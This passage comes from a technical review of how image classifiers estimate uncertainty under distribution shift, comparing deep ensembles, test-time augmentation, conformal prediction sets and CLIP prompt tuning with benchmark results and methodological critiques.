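Disagreement would be most useful if it revealed cases where each network is confident but the networks contradict one another. Such contradictions do not appear to be a special sign of shift, because diversity was not higher on the shifted images after the adjustment. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution in treating an ensemble's disagreement as its epistemic uncertainty. In an example where they could do exact Bayesian inference, the posterior variance did rise on unfamiliar data after a similar adjustment. They conclude that members of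 a deep ensemble are not true samples from the posterior.

### Larger single networks

Abe and colleagues also tested whether a single, larger network could provide the same benefits as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one much wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. Ensembling and widening also tended to improve predictions on the same images. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

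A broader test used the observation that a model's accuracy on ordinary data largely predicts its accuracy on a given shifted dataset. Suppose single networks with 95 percent accuracy on ordinary images typically reach 80 percent on shifted ones. An ensemble with the same accuracy on ordinary images would have "effective robustness" if it reached clearly more than 80 percent on the shifted ones.

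The ensembles in this test showed no such advantage. They followed almost the same trend as 137 single networks on CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet, with coefficients that differed by at most 1 percent. Abe and colleagues found the same pattern for negative log-likelihood, the Brier score and a calibration measure based on squared errors. They could not run this test with ECE, because a single network's ECE on ordinary data hardly predicted its ECE on shifted data. Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble and ensembles that mixed different network designs had no effective robustness either.

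This finding is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark. An ensemble does better under shift than its own members, but only about as well as one would expect from any model that is equally good on ordinary data. Ovadia and colleagues' wider networks did not match their ensembles, so adding weights doesn't automatically produce such a model. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble can be difficult, and still recommend ensembling as a simple and reliable way to improve predictions.

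### The cost of keeping an ensemble

The usual objection to ensembles is that they multiply the computation. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) reduces this computation for systems that accept confident predictions and reject uncertain ones, for example by sending them to a person. Its second network runs only if the first network's confidence falls within a window around the acceptance threshold, because the second network would rarely change the decision when that confidence is far from the threshold.

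With a window that contained 20 percent of ordinary images, a pair of 50-layer networks gave these results on ImageNet:

| System | Predictions accepted at a 5 percent error rate | Computation per image (billion multiplications) | Processor time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 4.09 | 39.7 ms |
| Both networks on every image | 57.5% | 8.18 | 84.2 ms |
| Second network only within the window | 57.0% | 4.91 | 50.6 ms |

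The selective system kept most of the ensemble's gain for about 20 percent more computation than a single network, but it still has to store both networks. With another family of networks, it accepted about as many predictions as a larger single network while using less than 30 percent of that network's computation. This weakens the case for replacing an ensemble with one larger network.

Xia and Bouganis also tested how well the systems could detect and reject images from classes absent from training, for which no prediction could be correct. Ensembles reliably did this better than their members, whereas larger single networks were not consistently better than smaller ones. This seems to favour ensembles more than Abe and colleagues' results do, but their images came from familiar classes, where a prediction can still be correct.

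Distribution shift can also reduce the savings, because the second network runs more often than planned if many unfamiliar images fall within the window. Xia and Bouganis restored the speed by choosing a new window from the confidence values of the test data, which requires no labels. A more serious limitation is that the method does not check first predictions that are confident but wrong. Chen and colleagues' threshold for extra views has the same limitation. Xia and Bouganis did not measure calibration under covariate shift, so their results are more about how much computation ensembles need than about how reliable ensembles are on a new scanner.

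### Ensembles with different network designs

Members of a standard deep ensemble share one architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections. Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) vary the architecture in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*. Their method trains a large pool of networks with different architectures, drawn at random or found by repeatedly modifying promising ones. It then builds the ensemble by repeatedly adding whichever network most reduces the average's loss on validation data, the same way greedy policy search builds a set of views.

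Zaidi and colleagues chose ensemble members on corrupted validation images to prepare for distribution shift, then tested the ensembles on images with other types of corruption. At the highest corruption intensity, an ensemble of ten networks found by the evolutionary search had an error rate of 37.4 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.1 percent for a standard deep ensemble whose architecture had also been selected on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100 the error rates were 61.4 and 64.3 percent, but on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they were nearly equal at 70.2 and 70.5 percent.

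The searched ensemble, which was more varied, did better than the standard ensemble on ordinary CIFAR-10 images even though its members were individually worse. Their mean negative log-likelihood was 0.493, compared with 0.438 for the standard ensemble's members, but they disagreed more often relative to their error rate (0.94 against 0.82). But diversity alone was not enough. The members of a deep ensemble with another published architecture disagreed just as much but were weaker still, with a mean negative log-likelihood of 0.552, and the ensemble's error rate was slightly higher than the searched ensemble's (9.7 against 9.4 percent).

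Abe and colleagues found no effective robustness in ensembles with mixed architectures, but they had grouped networks at random from those with similar accuracy on ordinary data. Zaidi and colleagues selected networks that worked well together on corrupted images, which may explain much of the difference between the two results. In their tests on Tiny ImageNet, choosing among different random starts of a single architecture did not close the gap, so variation in architecture seems to have contributed too.

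The method requires a pool of 200 to 400 trained networks, although most need training only once and the final ensemble is no larger than usual. The search worked about as well with a tenth of the validation images, so a hospital could try it with a fairly small labelled set if it had some idea of what kind of shift to expect.

### When ensembles become underconfident

Averaging lowers confidence, which improves calibration only if the members were overconfident to begin with. Rahaman and Thiery showed how much the starting point matters by calibrating the same CIFAR-100 networks at different stages:

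| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Average of the original networks, then one temperature | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

The original networks were overconfident, so averaging reduced their ECE. After each network was calibrated separately, averaging raised the ECE from 0.021 to 0.132. Accuracy stayed the same, but confidence became far too low.

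Some training methods also make ensembles underconfident. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues studied this effect with mixup in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020). Mixup labels a blended training image that is 70 percent cat and 30 percent dog as "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog", which discourages the network from giving any class a probability near 1. This can correct the overconfidence of a single network, but averaging then lowers the confidence again and makes the ensemble underconfident.

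Wen and colleagues found this with deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble. Label smoothing, which replaces a label of 1 with a slightly lower value, had the same effect. AugMix, which combines several alterations of an image but leaves the label unchanged, did not have this effect, so the cause seems to be the softened labels rather than strong augmentation in general.

The lower confidence can be an advantage on corrupted images. The following results are for four-member BatchEnsembles on CIFAR-100. CAMixup, Wen and colleagues' method, applies mixup only to classes on which the model is currently overconfident.

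| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted images | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 83.6% | 0.030 | 67.1% | 0.071 |
| AugMix and mixup | 83.8% | 0.042 | 69.3% | 0.048 |
| AugMix and CAMixup | 83.7% | 0.024 | 68.7% | 0.044 |

Adding mixup worsened calibration on ordinary images but improved it on corrupted ones, where networks tend to be overconfident. On CIFAR-10, however, mixup worsened both, raising the ECE from 0.010 to 0.017 on ordinary images and from 0.026 to 0.028 on corrupted ones.

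CAMixup checks each class on validation images after every pass through the training data. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, it used mixup in more than 80 percent of passes for cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, and in fewer than 10 percent for cars and ships. It had the lowest ECE in the table on both ordinary and corrupted images, but was slightly less accurate than full mixup.

*Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) trains each ensemble member with a different type of augmentation. Mixing some unaltered images into the training data avoids poor calibration on ordinary images. The method improved both accuracy and calibration on ordinary and shifted data, which is further evidence that augmentation and ensembling can work well together.

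An underconfident ensemble can remain poorly calibrated on corrupted images. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with strong mixup on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with added noise. The single networks had an ECE of 0.066. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy from 59.4 to 64.6 percent but also raised the ECE to 0.151. Fitting one temperature to the average reduced the ECE to 0.017.

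This seems to contradict the benefit that Wen and colleagues found on corrupted images, but Rahaman and Thiery's ensemble was very underconfident even on ordinary images, with an ECE of 0.139. The noise lowered its accuracy by only about 6 percentage points, probably too little to cancel out that underconfidence. Wen and colleagues' ensembles were much closer to calibrated on ordinary images, so corruption could more easily make them overconfident. In their experiments, adding temperature scaling to CAMixup improved calibration on ordinary images but not on shifted ones.

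## Benchmark experiments with averages over transformed images

Test-time augmentation takes less compute to try than a deep ensemble, but its results on shifted data vary more. On small corrupted photographs, averaging over well-chosen transformations reduced the errors of several networks by between a tenth and a sixth. On small medical images, averaging over a standard mix of flips, rotations, crops and colour changes lowered one network's accuracy from 87 to 55 percent.

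### Views chosen on clean images

Molchanov and colleagues tested greedy policy search (GPS) on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with 15 types of corruption at five levels. They chose the policy's views using only clean validation images, so the results show whether the policy still works under distribution shift.

The table gives average error rates on the two corrupted CIFAR datasets. The last three columns are for 100 views per image. "Tuned random changes" are random mixtures of colour and shape changes, with a single overall strength that Molchanov and colleagues tuned on clean images.

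| Dataset and network | Single view | Random crops and flips | Tuned random changes | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.9% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 11.7% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 8.0% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 35.3% | 33.5% | 33.3% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG | 36.8% | 33.0% | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 30.8% | 28.9% | 26.4% | 26.6% |

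Every kind of averaging helped. GPS was usually best, but tuned random changes did about as well for two of the CIFAR-100 networks, so the greedy search can't explain most of the gain for those networks. Strong distortions helped more than mild crops and flips, even though the images were already corrupted.

This probably depends on how the networks were trained. Molchanov and colleagues trained them for 2,000 passes over the data with very strong distortions. Networks trained with only crops and flips quickly lost accuracy on clean images as the test-time distortions became stronger. For those networks, GPS selected distortions about half as strong and left the image unaltered much more often.

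The ImageNet results were less favourable. The benchmark's score is a network's error on corrupted images divided by an older network's error, so lower is better. A 50-layer ResNet scored 0.687 with a single central view, 0.701 with 20 random crops and flips, and 0.673 with 20 GPS views. With only five views, GPS scored 0.699, which was worse than the single view.

The same 20 crops and flips raised accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 79.2 to 80.6 percent, so someone who tested them only on clean images would have missed the harm they do on corrupted ones. The comparison may exaggerate that harm, however, because the corrupted images come already cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, and Molchanov and colleagues chose the crop sizes for full-size photographs.

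### Choosing views for each image

GPS applies the same views to every image, although a blurred photograph and a noisy one may need different views. In *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2020) trained a second, small network to choose the views for each image from twelve candidates: the unaltered image, two rotations, two zooms, and several changes of colour, contrast and sharpness.

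To make training data for the small network, Kim and colleagues ran the main classifier on all twelve versions of each training image and recorded the losses. The small network then learned to rank the twelve versions by loss, using only the unaltered image as input. At test time, it ranks the versions of a new image, and the classifier runs only on the k versions with the lowest predicted losses. If k is more than 1, the user averages the predictions.

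The small network's training images included 15 types of corruption, and Kim and colleagues kept four other types for testing. These are the error rates of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100:

| Views | Relative cost | Clean images | 15 known corruptions | 4 new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single central view | 1 | 21.4% | 45.2% | 41.6% |
| Five crops | 5 | 21.5% | 45.3% | 41.6% |
| One random candidate | 1 | 27.3% | 47.2% | 43.5% |
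| Lowest predicted loss | 1.01 | 20.5% | 41.9% | 37.6% |
| Two lowest, each also mirrored | 4.02 | 20.4% | 39.9% | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement came from selecting a view. In the fourth row, which involves no averaging, one well-chosen view removed 3.2 percentage points of error on the known corruptions. Averaging four views removed another 2.0. A randomly chosen view made the classifier less accurate, especially on clean images.

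The advantage was much smaller on ImageNet. For a standard 50-layer ResNet, the best single view lowered the corruption score from 78.9 to 75.5 on the known corruptions, but only from 75.4 to 74.3 on the new ones. With two views each on the new corruptions, GPS was slightly ahead of Kim and colleagues' method, at 73.3 against 73.6, although they conclude that their method outperforms GPS. Ten plain crops reached 73.0.

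If the user knows which corruptions to expect, they could train the classifier itself on them. Kim and colleagues tried this with another CIFAR-100 network. Their error rates for the 15 known corruptions average 30.1 percent with this training, 33.2 percent with selecting one view, and 36.2 percent with neither. But training on the corruptions raised the error rate on clean images from 23.3 to 25.2 percent, and of the four new corruptions, it clearly helped only with speckle noise, which resembles the noise used in training. Selecting one view left the error rate on clean images unchanged and reduced errors on all four new corruptions.

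The small network's rankings were not very accurate. On ImageNet test images, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was only 0.30, and Kim and colleagues could not train a useful predictor for classifiers trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another. They also calculated that always choosing the view with the lowest true loss would bring accuracy on corrupted images close to accuracy on clean ones. That calculation uses the correct labels, so it gives an upper limit that real selection methods are unlikely to reach.

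### Better confidence without new answers

Conde and colleagues tested V-ATTA and M-ATTA, which adjust only the classifier's confidence, under two distribution shifts. They fitted all the weights on 1,000 images from the original dataset. For the first shift, they added random noise and blur to CIFAR-10 test images. For the second, they trained a classifier on AID, a collection of aerial photographs, and tested it on 1,000 images from UC Merced, another such collection, in ten classes that both contain.

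The table compares the two methods with temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which both need only one forward pass per image. Isotonic regression replaces each predicted confidence with a value from a rising curve fitted to validation data.

| Method | Noisy CIFAR-10: ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood | Aerial images: ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
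| No correction | 0.313 | 0.701 | 2.35 | 0.306 | 0.747 | 3.25 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.224 | 0.626 | 1.60 | 0.200 | 0.685 | 2.26 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.200 | 0.618 | 1.58 | 0.239 | 0.709 | 2.33 |
| M-ATTA | 0.206 | 0.596 | 1.55 | 0.206 | 0.687 | 2.30 |
| V-ATTA | 0.205 | 0.602 | 1.53 | 0.190 | 0.673 | 2.15 |

V-ATTA was better than temperature scaling on every measure, but temperature scaling alone achieved most of the improvement. On the aerial images, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error by 0.106, and V-ATTA reduced it by only 0.010 more. Isotonic regression had the lowest ECE on the noisy images. Dirichlet calibration had the best Brier score on the aerial images (0.667), but it can change the predicted class, which gives it an advantage on that score.

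An ECE of 0.19 is still high, given that the classifier's ECE on ordinary AID images was 0.031 without any correction. The corrected confidences would still mislead a user who relied on them for UC Merced images.

M-ATTA has many more weights than V-ATTA. It always had the better Brier score on the validation images that Conde and colleagues used for fitting, but V-ATTA did better on the CIFAR test images without added noise. They attribute this to overfitting. V-ATTA also did better on the UC Merced images. The simpler method seems safer when there is little fitting data and it comes from a different source than the test data.

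### Noise along principal components

Flips and crops make sense only for images. Jelea, Belbachir and Leordeanu (2025), in *Learning from Random Subspace Exploration*, propose a transformation for any numerical input, which they call generalized test-time augmentation. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions u_i along which a dataset varies most. To make a view of an input I, the method computes the input's position along each direction, adds random noise, and converts the result back:

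p_i = I · u_i

I′ = Σ_i (p_i + e_i) u_i, with e_i ~ N(0, σ_i²)

The user averages the model's predictions over many such views. According to Jelea and colleagues, the views should look like plausible data because the directions come from the data, and the independent noise should break up misleading structures such as shadows and clutter. Their noise formula gives some reason to doubt that the views will look plausible. It sets σ_i to the data's range along direction i, times a constant, divided by the share of variance that direction explains. The range grows roughly with the square root of the variance, so the noise is strongest along the directions in which real data vary least.

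On CIFAR-100, the method was the only one of eight kinds of test-time augmentation that improved a large network with 89.9 percent accuracy. It reduced errors by 2.0 percent, which raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. Random crops increased errors by 34 percent and rotations by 13 percent. For each image and each method, Jelea and colleagues used the transformation strength that gave the most confident average. That rule needs no labels, but it may favour confident errors.

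Jelea and colleagues tested distribution shift by blurring photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The method's advantage over colour changes grew as the blur increased. However, they chose the settings that gave each method its best score on each test image, which requires knowing the correct answers. A user wouldn't have those answers, so the experiment only shows what the method could achieve with perfect settings.

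The clearest evidence from difficult images comes from underwater videos of salmon, where the task was to mark the pixels that belong to fish. A single network's overlap with the correct regions was 0.920 (1 would be perfect), 15 separately trained networks reached 0.923, and one network with generalized test-time augmentation reached 0.930. The test set had only 30 images, from two videos, and each score uses whichever cut-off for calling a pixel "fish" gave the best result. The method also reduced errors slightly on ordinary data of other kinds, by 3.2 percent for house prices and 1.7 percent for speech recognition.

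The fish experiment also shows that a transformation can reduce bias, the error that all views share. On validation images, Jelea and colleagues separated the error of the average into variance and bias. With enough views, the variance was negligible. As they increased the noise, the bias first fell and then rose.

### Correct predictions turned wrong

Most studies report only the net change in accuracy, which hides how many correct predictions averaging makes wrong. Shanmugam and colleagues counted these separately from the predictions that averaging corrected, for four networks on ImageNet and on a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers. The test images had no distribution shift.

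Averaging predictions over 30 standard views of each image raised the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 69.4 to 71.0 percent. A little over a third of the changed labels were new errors, so averaging corrected slightly more than three predictions per 100 images and made slightly fewer than two wrong.

The spoiled predictions were not random. On ImageNet, Shanmugam and colleagues found three types of images whose labels changed often:

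- Some images show an object and one of its parts, both of which are ImageNet classes. Crops favour the smaller object, so a palace became a "dome". In other such images the smaller object was the official label, and the same tendency corrected the prediction.
- Some images contain several objects, such as a piano and a trombone. Crops can move the prediction from one to the other, again often towards the smaller object.
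- Some classes look alike. Zooming in on an Egyptian cat emphasizes its fur and makes it look like a tabby. A leatherback turtle differs from a terrapin partly in size, which is harder to judge after a change of scale.

Among the flowers, averaging helped most with roses because a crop still shows the texture of the petals. It hurt most with bougainvilleas, probably because crops often cut off the white stamen that distinguishes them. Averaging can affect two classes differently even if the network is equally good at both. For example, it helped a 50-layer ResNet with primulas but not with sword lilies, whose photographs vary more in texture, scale and colour.

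Average accuracy over all classes can therefore hide a consistent drop in accuracy for one class. In a medical dataset, crops might similarly remove the small sign that identifies a rare disease, and overall accuracy would hardly change.

Learned weights can undo some of this damage. The next table compares the plain mean with learned weights from either AugTTA or ClassTTA, whichever did better on a small validation set. "Expanded" means the 128-view policy.

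| Dataset, network and policy | Original | Mean | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, MobileNetV2, standard | 90.3% | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| Flowers, ResNet-50, standard | 91.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, standard | 75.8% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, expanded | 75.5% | 75.9% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, small network, expanded | 74.4% | 73.4% | 73.2% |

The weights for ImageNet excluded every view with a 10 percent zoom, which is consistent with the errors caused by zooming in. For the expanded policy on the 50-layer ResNet, only 37 of the 128 views had a weight above zero, so the user could skip the rest. Shears, blacked-out patches, and changes in contrast or brightness consistently received no weight.

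Learned weights improved the flower results for MobileNetV2 most, and a separate weight for each class worked better there. They hardly changed the ImageNet results with the standard policy. On CIFAR-100 with the expanded policy, both the plain mean and the learned weights did worse than no averaging, although a GPS policy of three views raised accuracy to 75.1 percent. All these rules were fitted to labelled images like those in the test set. None of the experiments tested whether the weights would still prevent errors on corrupted images or images from another source.

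### Sets of answers with a coverage guarantee

A classifier can also express uncertainty by returning a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used averaged predictions to make the sets smaller.

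The method needs n labelled calibration cases that played no part in training. For each case x and possible answer y, it computes a score

c(x, y) = (total probability of all classes ranked above y) + u · p(y|x)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The score is low if the network ranks y near the top. The method computes the score of the correct answer for every calibration case, sorts these n scores, and takes the k-th smallest as a threshold, with

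k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the acceptable error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new case, the set contains every answer with a score below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest calibration score. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct answer if that score is among the first 95, which has a probability of 95 percent. This holds even if the network is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but a poor network will produce large sets.

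The argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If blur makes the network rank correct answers lower, their scores rise while the threshold set on clean images stays the same. If 15 percent of these scores are above the threshold, the sets contain the correct answer only 85 percent of the time, not the 95 percent the user expects.

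With test-time augmentation, the score uses the averaged probabilities instead of those from a single run. Shanmugam and colleagues used a fifth of their labelled images to learn one weight per view and the rest to calibrate the threshold. They kept the two groups separate because fitting the weights to the calibration images could make those images score lower than new ones, which would break exchangeability.

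For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, twelve kinds of transformations gave these average set sizes:

| Target coverage | Single run | Plain mean of views | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37.8 | 35.6 | 31.2 |
| 95% | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

Coverage stayed at or slightly above the target in all nine cases. These results use a version of the score that also penalizes large sets. At 99 percent coverage, a 101-layer network with learned weights produced about 26 answers per set, compared with 29.6 for a 152-layer network without augmentation. On a dataset of 200 bird species with far fewer labelled images, the learned weights did not reliably improve the results at this coverage level.

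The sets became smaller mainly because averaging moved the correct answer up the ranking, for example from 200th to 100th place. Averaging had corrected the top answer for only 3 percent of the images whose sets shrank. Studies that measure only accuracy and top-class confidence would miss this benefit.

Shanmugam and colleagues then applied the conformal method to ImageNet photographs with four types of corruption, using weights and a threshold from clean images. Augmentation made the prediction sets 14 percent smaller on average, and they contained the correct answer at least as often as the sets made without it. But coverage was below its target with and without augmentation, so "no loss of coverage" means only that augmentation didn't reduce it. Averaging can make the sets more useful under distribution shift, but it can't restore the guaranteed coverage.

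### A failure on small medical images

In the studies so far, test-time augmentation usually brought at least a small net gain. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, an April 2026 study by Daniel Nobrega Medeiros, found the opposite on three medical datasets, which contained 28 × 28 pixel images of colorectal tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. Medeiros trained four models on each dataset, ranging from logistic regression, which computes class scores directly from the pixels, to an 18-layer ResNet with 11 million weights.

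The views combined random flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops that kept at least 80 percent of the image, blur, and changes of up to 30 percent in brightness and contrast. The unaltered image was not among them. The table gives the accuracy of a single run on the unaltered image, then the accuracy of the average over 50 views.

| Model | Tissue | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
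| Logistic regression | 51.3% → 46.0% | 67.3% → 66.9% | 74.7% → 67.1% |
| Small fully connected network | 50.4% → 49.9% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 79.5% → 70.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 73.2% | 94.5% → 79.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 55.4% | 74.2% → 75.8% | 95.7% → 85.7% |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, by up to 31.6 percentage points. The exception was ResNet-18 on skin lesions, which gained 1.6 points, or about 32 of the 2,005 test images. The fully connected network lost only 0.1 points on the same dataset, or about two images. The study gives no spread over repeated training runs, so both of these small changes could be partly chance. The large losses on tissue and blood cells are far too big to be explained by chance.

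According to the abstract, the damage worsens with more views, but the study's curves mostly show a sharp drop at the first view and a partial recovery afterwards. On tissue, ResNet-18 lost about 43 points with one random view in place of the unaltered image and 31.6 points with 50 views. On blood cells, it lost 21.1 points with one view, 9.2 with ten and 10.0 with 50.

The average does better than a typical single view but worse than the unaltered image, which is the pattern a shared bias would produce.

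Averaging improved calibration in some cases and worsened it in others. For the small convolutional network on blood cells, the ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.136. For ResNet-18 on skin lesions, the only combination where accuracy also improved, it fell from 0.196 to 0.039. ResNet-18 was probably very overconfident on skin lesions, so lower confidence helped. The small convolutional network was already well calibrated, and averaging reduced its accuracy and changed its confidence.

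### Is batch normalization the cause?

Medeiros attributes the damage mainly to batch normalization, which both convolutional networks use. A batch-normalization layer rescales each internal feature z:

z′ = γ (z − μ) / √(v + ε) + β

Here γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. At test time, μ and v are the mean and variance that the layer recorded during training. Medeiros trained the networks on unaltered images, so these values describe the features of unaltered images only.

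Suppose a feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training. After normalization (and before γ and β), it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If blur lowers the feature's mean to 1.5 and its standard deviation to 0.5, the normalized feature has a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Later layers receive values unlike those they trained on, and the mismatch can grow from layer to layer. Every blurred view has this problem, so averaging doesn't correct it.

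The networks with batch normalization had the largest losses on tissue, but batch normalization can't be the only cause. Logistic regression and the fully connected network don't use it, and they lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells, nearly as much as the 10.0 points that ResNet-18 lost. A simpler explanation for much of the loss may be that none of the models had trained on rotated, cropped or recoloured images, so little in their training would have led them to classify these images like the originals. Training the same networks with augmentation, or without batch normalization, would help to separate the two explanations, but the study included neither experiment.

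Medeiros tested the explanation more directly by recomputing the means and variances from transformed test images, which means the model is no longer fixed. On blood cells with ten views, this reduced ResNet-18's loss to 1.3 points, compared with 7.2 points when the average included the unaltered image but the model kept the old statistics. On tissue, where the losses were largest, recomputing the statistics made the results worse. The mismatch therefore seems to explain a good part of the loss on blood cells, but the evidence on tissue is weak.

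Molchanov and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem. When a rotation or shift left part of an image empty, they filled the gap with mirrored pixels instead of black ones to keep the transformed images' statistics close to those of the originals.

### Partial remedies and the limits of the result

Including the unaltered image helped most when there were few views. With one transformed view, it reduced the small convolutional network's loss on tissue from 37.0 to 8.6 points, and ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 21.1 to 2.6 points. With ten transformed views, the unaltered image has one eleventh of the weight in a plain mean, and most of the benefit disappears. A fixed, larger weight for the unaltered image might preserve the benefit, but *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* does not test learned weights.

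Milder transformations also lowered accuracy less. For ResNet-18 on blood cells, averaging over 25 views gave 90.1 percent accuracy with changes to brightness, contrast and blur alone, 88.1 percent with flips, rotations and crops, and 85.4 percent with both. The unaltered image gave 95.7 percent. Replacing the mean with a majority vote or a confidence-weighted mean made little difference.

The very small images probably made the losses larger. A 15-degree rotation blends neighbouring pixels, which changes a large share of the values in a 28 × 28 image and can erase the fine texture that distinguishes types of tissue. Quarter turns and flips only rearrange the pixels. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues' pretrained tissue models gained about half a percentage point from averaging over the eight orientations that quarter turns and flips produce, while Medeiros's networks lost so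 much.

Medeiros also trained every model from scratch for at most 30 passes, and acknowledges that pretrained networks may have more robust normalization statistics. The study therefore gives little evidence about how often test-time augmentation would fail in a hospital that uses large pretrained models at full resolution. It does show that ordinary-looking transformations can harm predictions more than averaging can correct, even when the original test images come from the same source as the training images.

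## Experiments that isolate each step in vision-language models

Medeiros's networks had never been trained on altered images. Vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of captioned web images, usually handle crops and flips better. Most research on averaging these models' predictions uses CLIP and nearly the same procedure, so researchers can change one step at a time and measure its effect.

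### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together so that an image and its caption receive similar embeddings (lists of numbers). To classify a photograph, the user writes a short text, called a prompt, for every possible class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a wolf". The text encoder turns the prompt for class c into an embedding t_c, and the image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding f. A softmax converts their similarities into probabilities:

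p(c|x) = exp( cos(f, t_c) / τ ) / Σ_k exp( cos(f, t_k) / τ )

The cosine is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ is a small number learned in training, so slight differences in similarity have a large effect on the probabilities. With τ = 0.01, for example, similarities of 0.27 for "dog" and 0.25 for "wolf" give "dog" a probability of 0.88.

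A user can add a class to CLIP by writing another prompt, without retraining the model. CLIP's accuracy still falls under distribution shift. Researchers usually measure this drop on ImageNet and four related datasets. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that standard ImageNet networks often misclassify. ViT-B/16, a commonly used version of CLIP, correctly classifies 66.7 percent of ImageNet images but only 47.9 percent of those in ImageNet-A.

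### The shared recipe

The recipe comes from test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Shu and colleagues introduced in 2022. For each test image, TPT does the following:

1. It makes 64 views, consisting of the original image and 63 random crops, some of them mirrored. A crop can cover as little as 8 percent of the image.
2. It runs CLIP on every view and keeps the 10 percent with the lowest entropy, which is six views.
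3. It averages the six predictions.
4. It takes one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the average.

The second step includes a filter because many crops miss the object. If a crop shows only grass, CLIP's prediction should ideally have high entropy, with probability spread across many classes.

The gradient step changes only the vectors that represent the words "a photo of a", while both encoders stay fixed. TPT then classifies the original image with the altered prompt and restores the old prompt before the next image. TPT is therefore a form of test-time adaptation. If it skipped the gradient step and used the average prediction as its answer, it would be test-time augmentation with a fixed model.

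### ZERO replaces the gradient step with a vote

Farina and colleagues asked what the gradient step does to the averaged prediction. Lowering the entropy usually means raising the probability of the class that is already on top, so they expected the top class ĉ to stay the same. They prove that it does if the update brings the entropy of the average to its minimum and if

p̄(ĉ) > (1/N) Σ_i [ p_i(ĉ) before the update − p_i(ĉ) after it ]

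The right side is the amount by which the average probability of ĉ falls. The condition therefore means only that ĉ still has some probability after the update. When the entropy is at its minimum of zero, one class has all the probability, and under this condition that class must be ĉ.

The measurements are more informative than this proof, because the proof's assumptions already contain nearly all of its conclusion and one gradient step doesn't bring the entropy to zero. TPT's step left the top class of the average unchanged for 95.7 percent of ImageNet images, and for between 91.2 and 96.8 percent of images on the four shifted datasets. Even among the tenth of ImageNet images with the highest initial entropy, the top class stayed the same for more than 82 percent.

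Skipping the step and using the average directly would rarely change the answer, but Farina and colleagues found that CLIP is overconfident on the views that go into the average. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.019 on the original ImageNet images and 0.132 on the retained views. The ECE rose from 0.083 to 0.222 on ImageNet-A and from 0.049 to 0.202 on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's accuracy on the retained views was similar to or higher than its accuracy on the originals, so the increase came from excess confidence.

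Farina and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to augmentation, but they measured only the views that passed the filter. Keeping the most confident predictions out of 64 will produce overconfidence by itself unless those predictions are also more often right, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of cropping from the effect of the filter.

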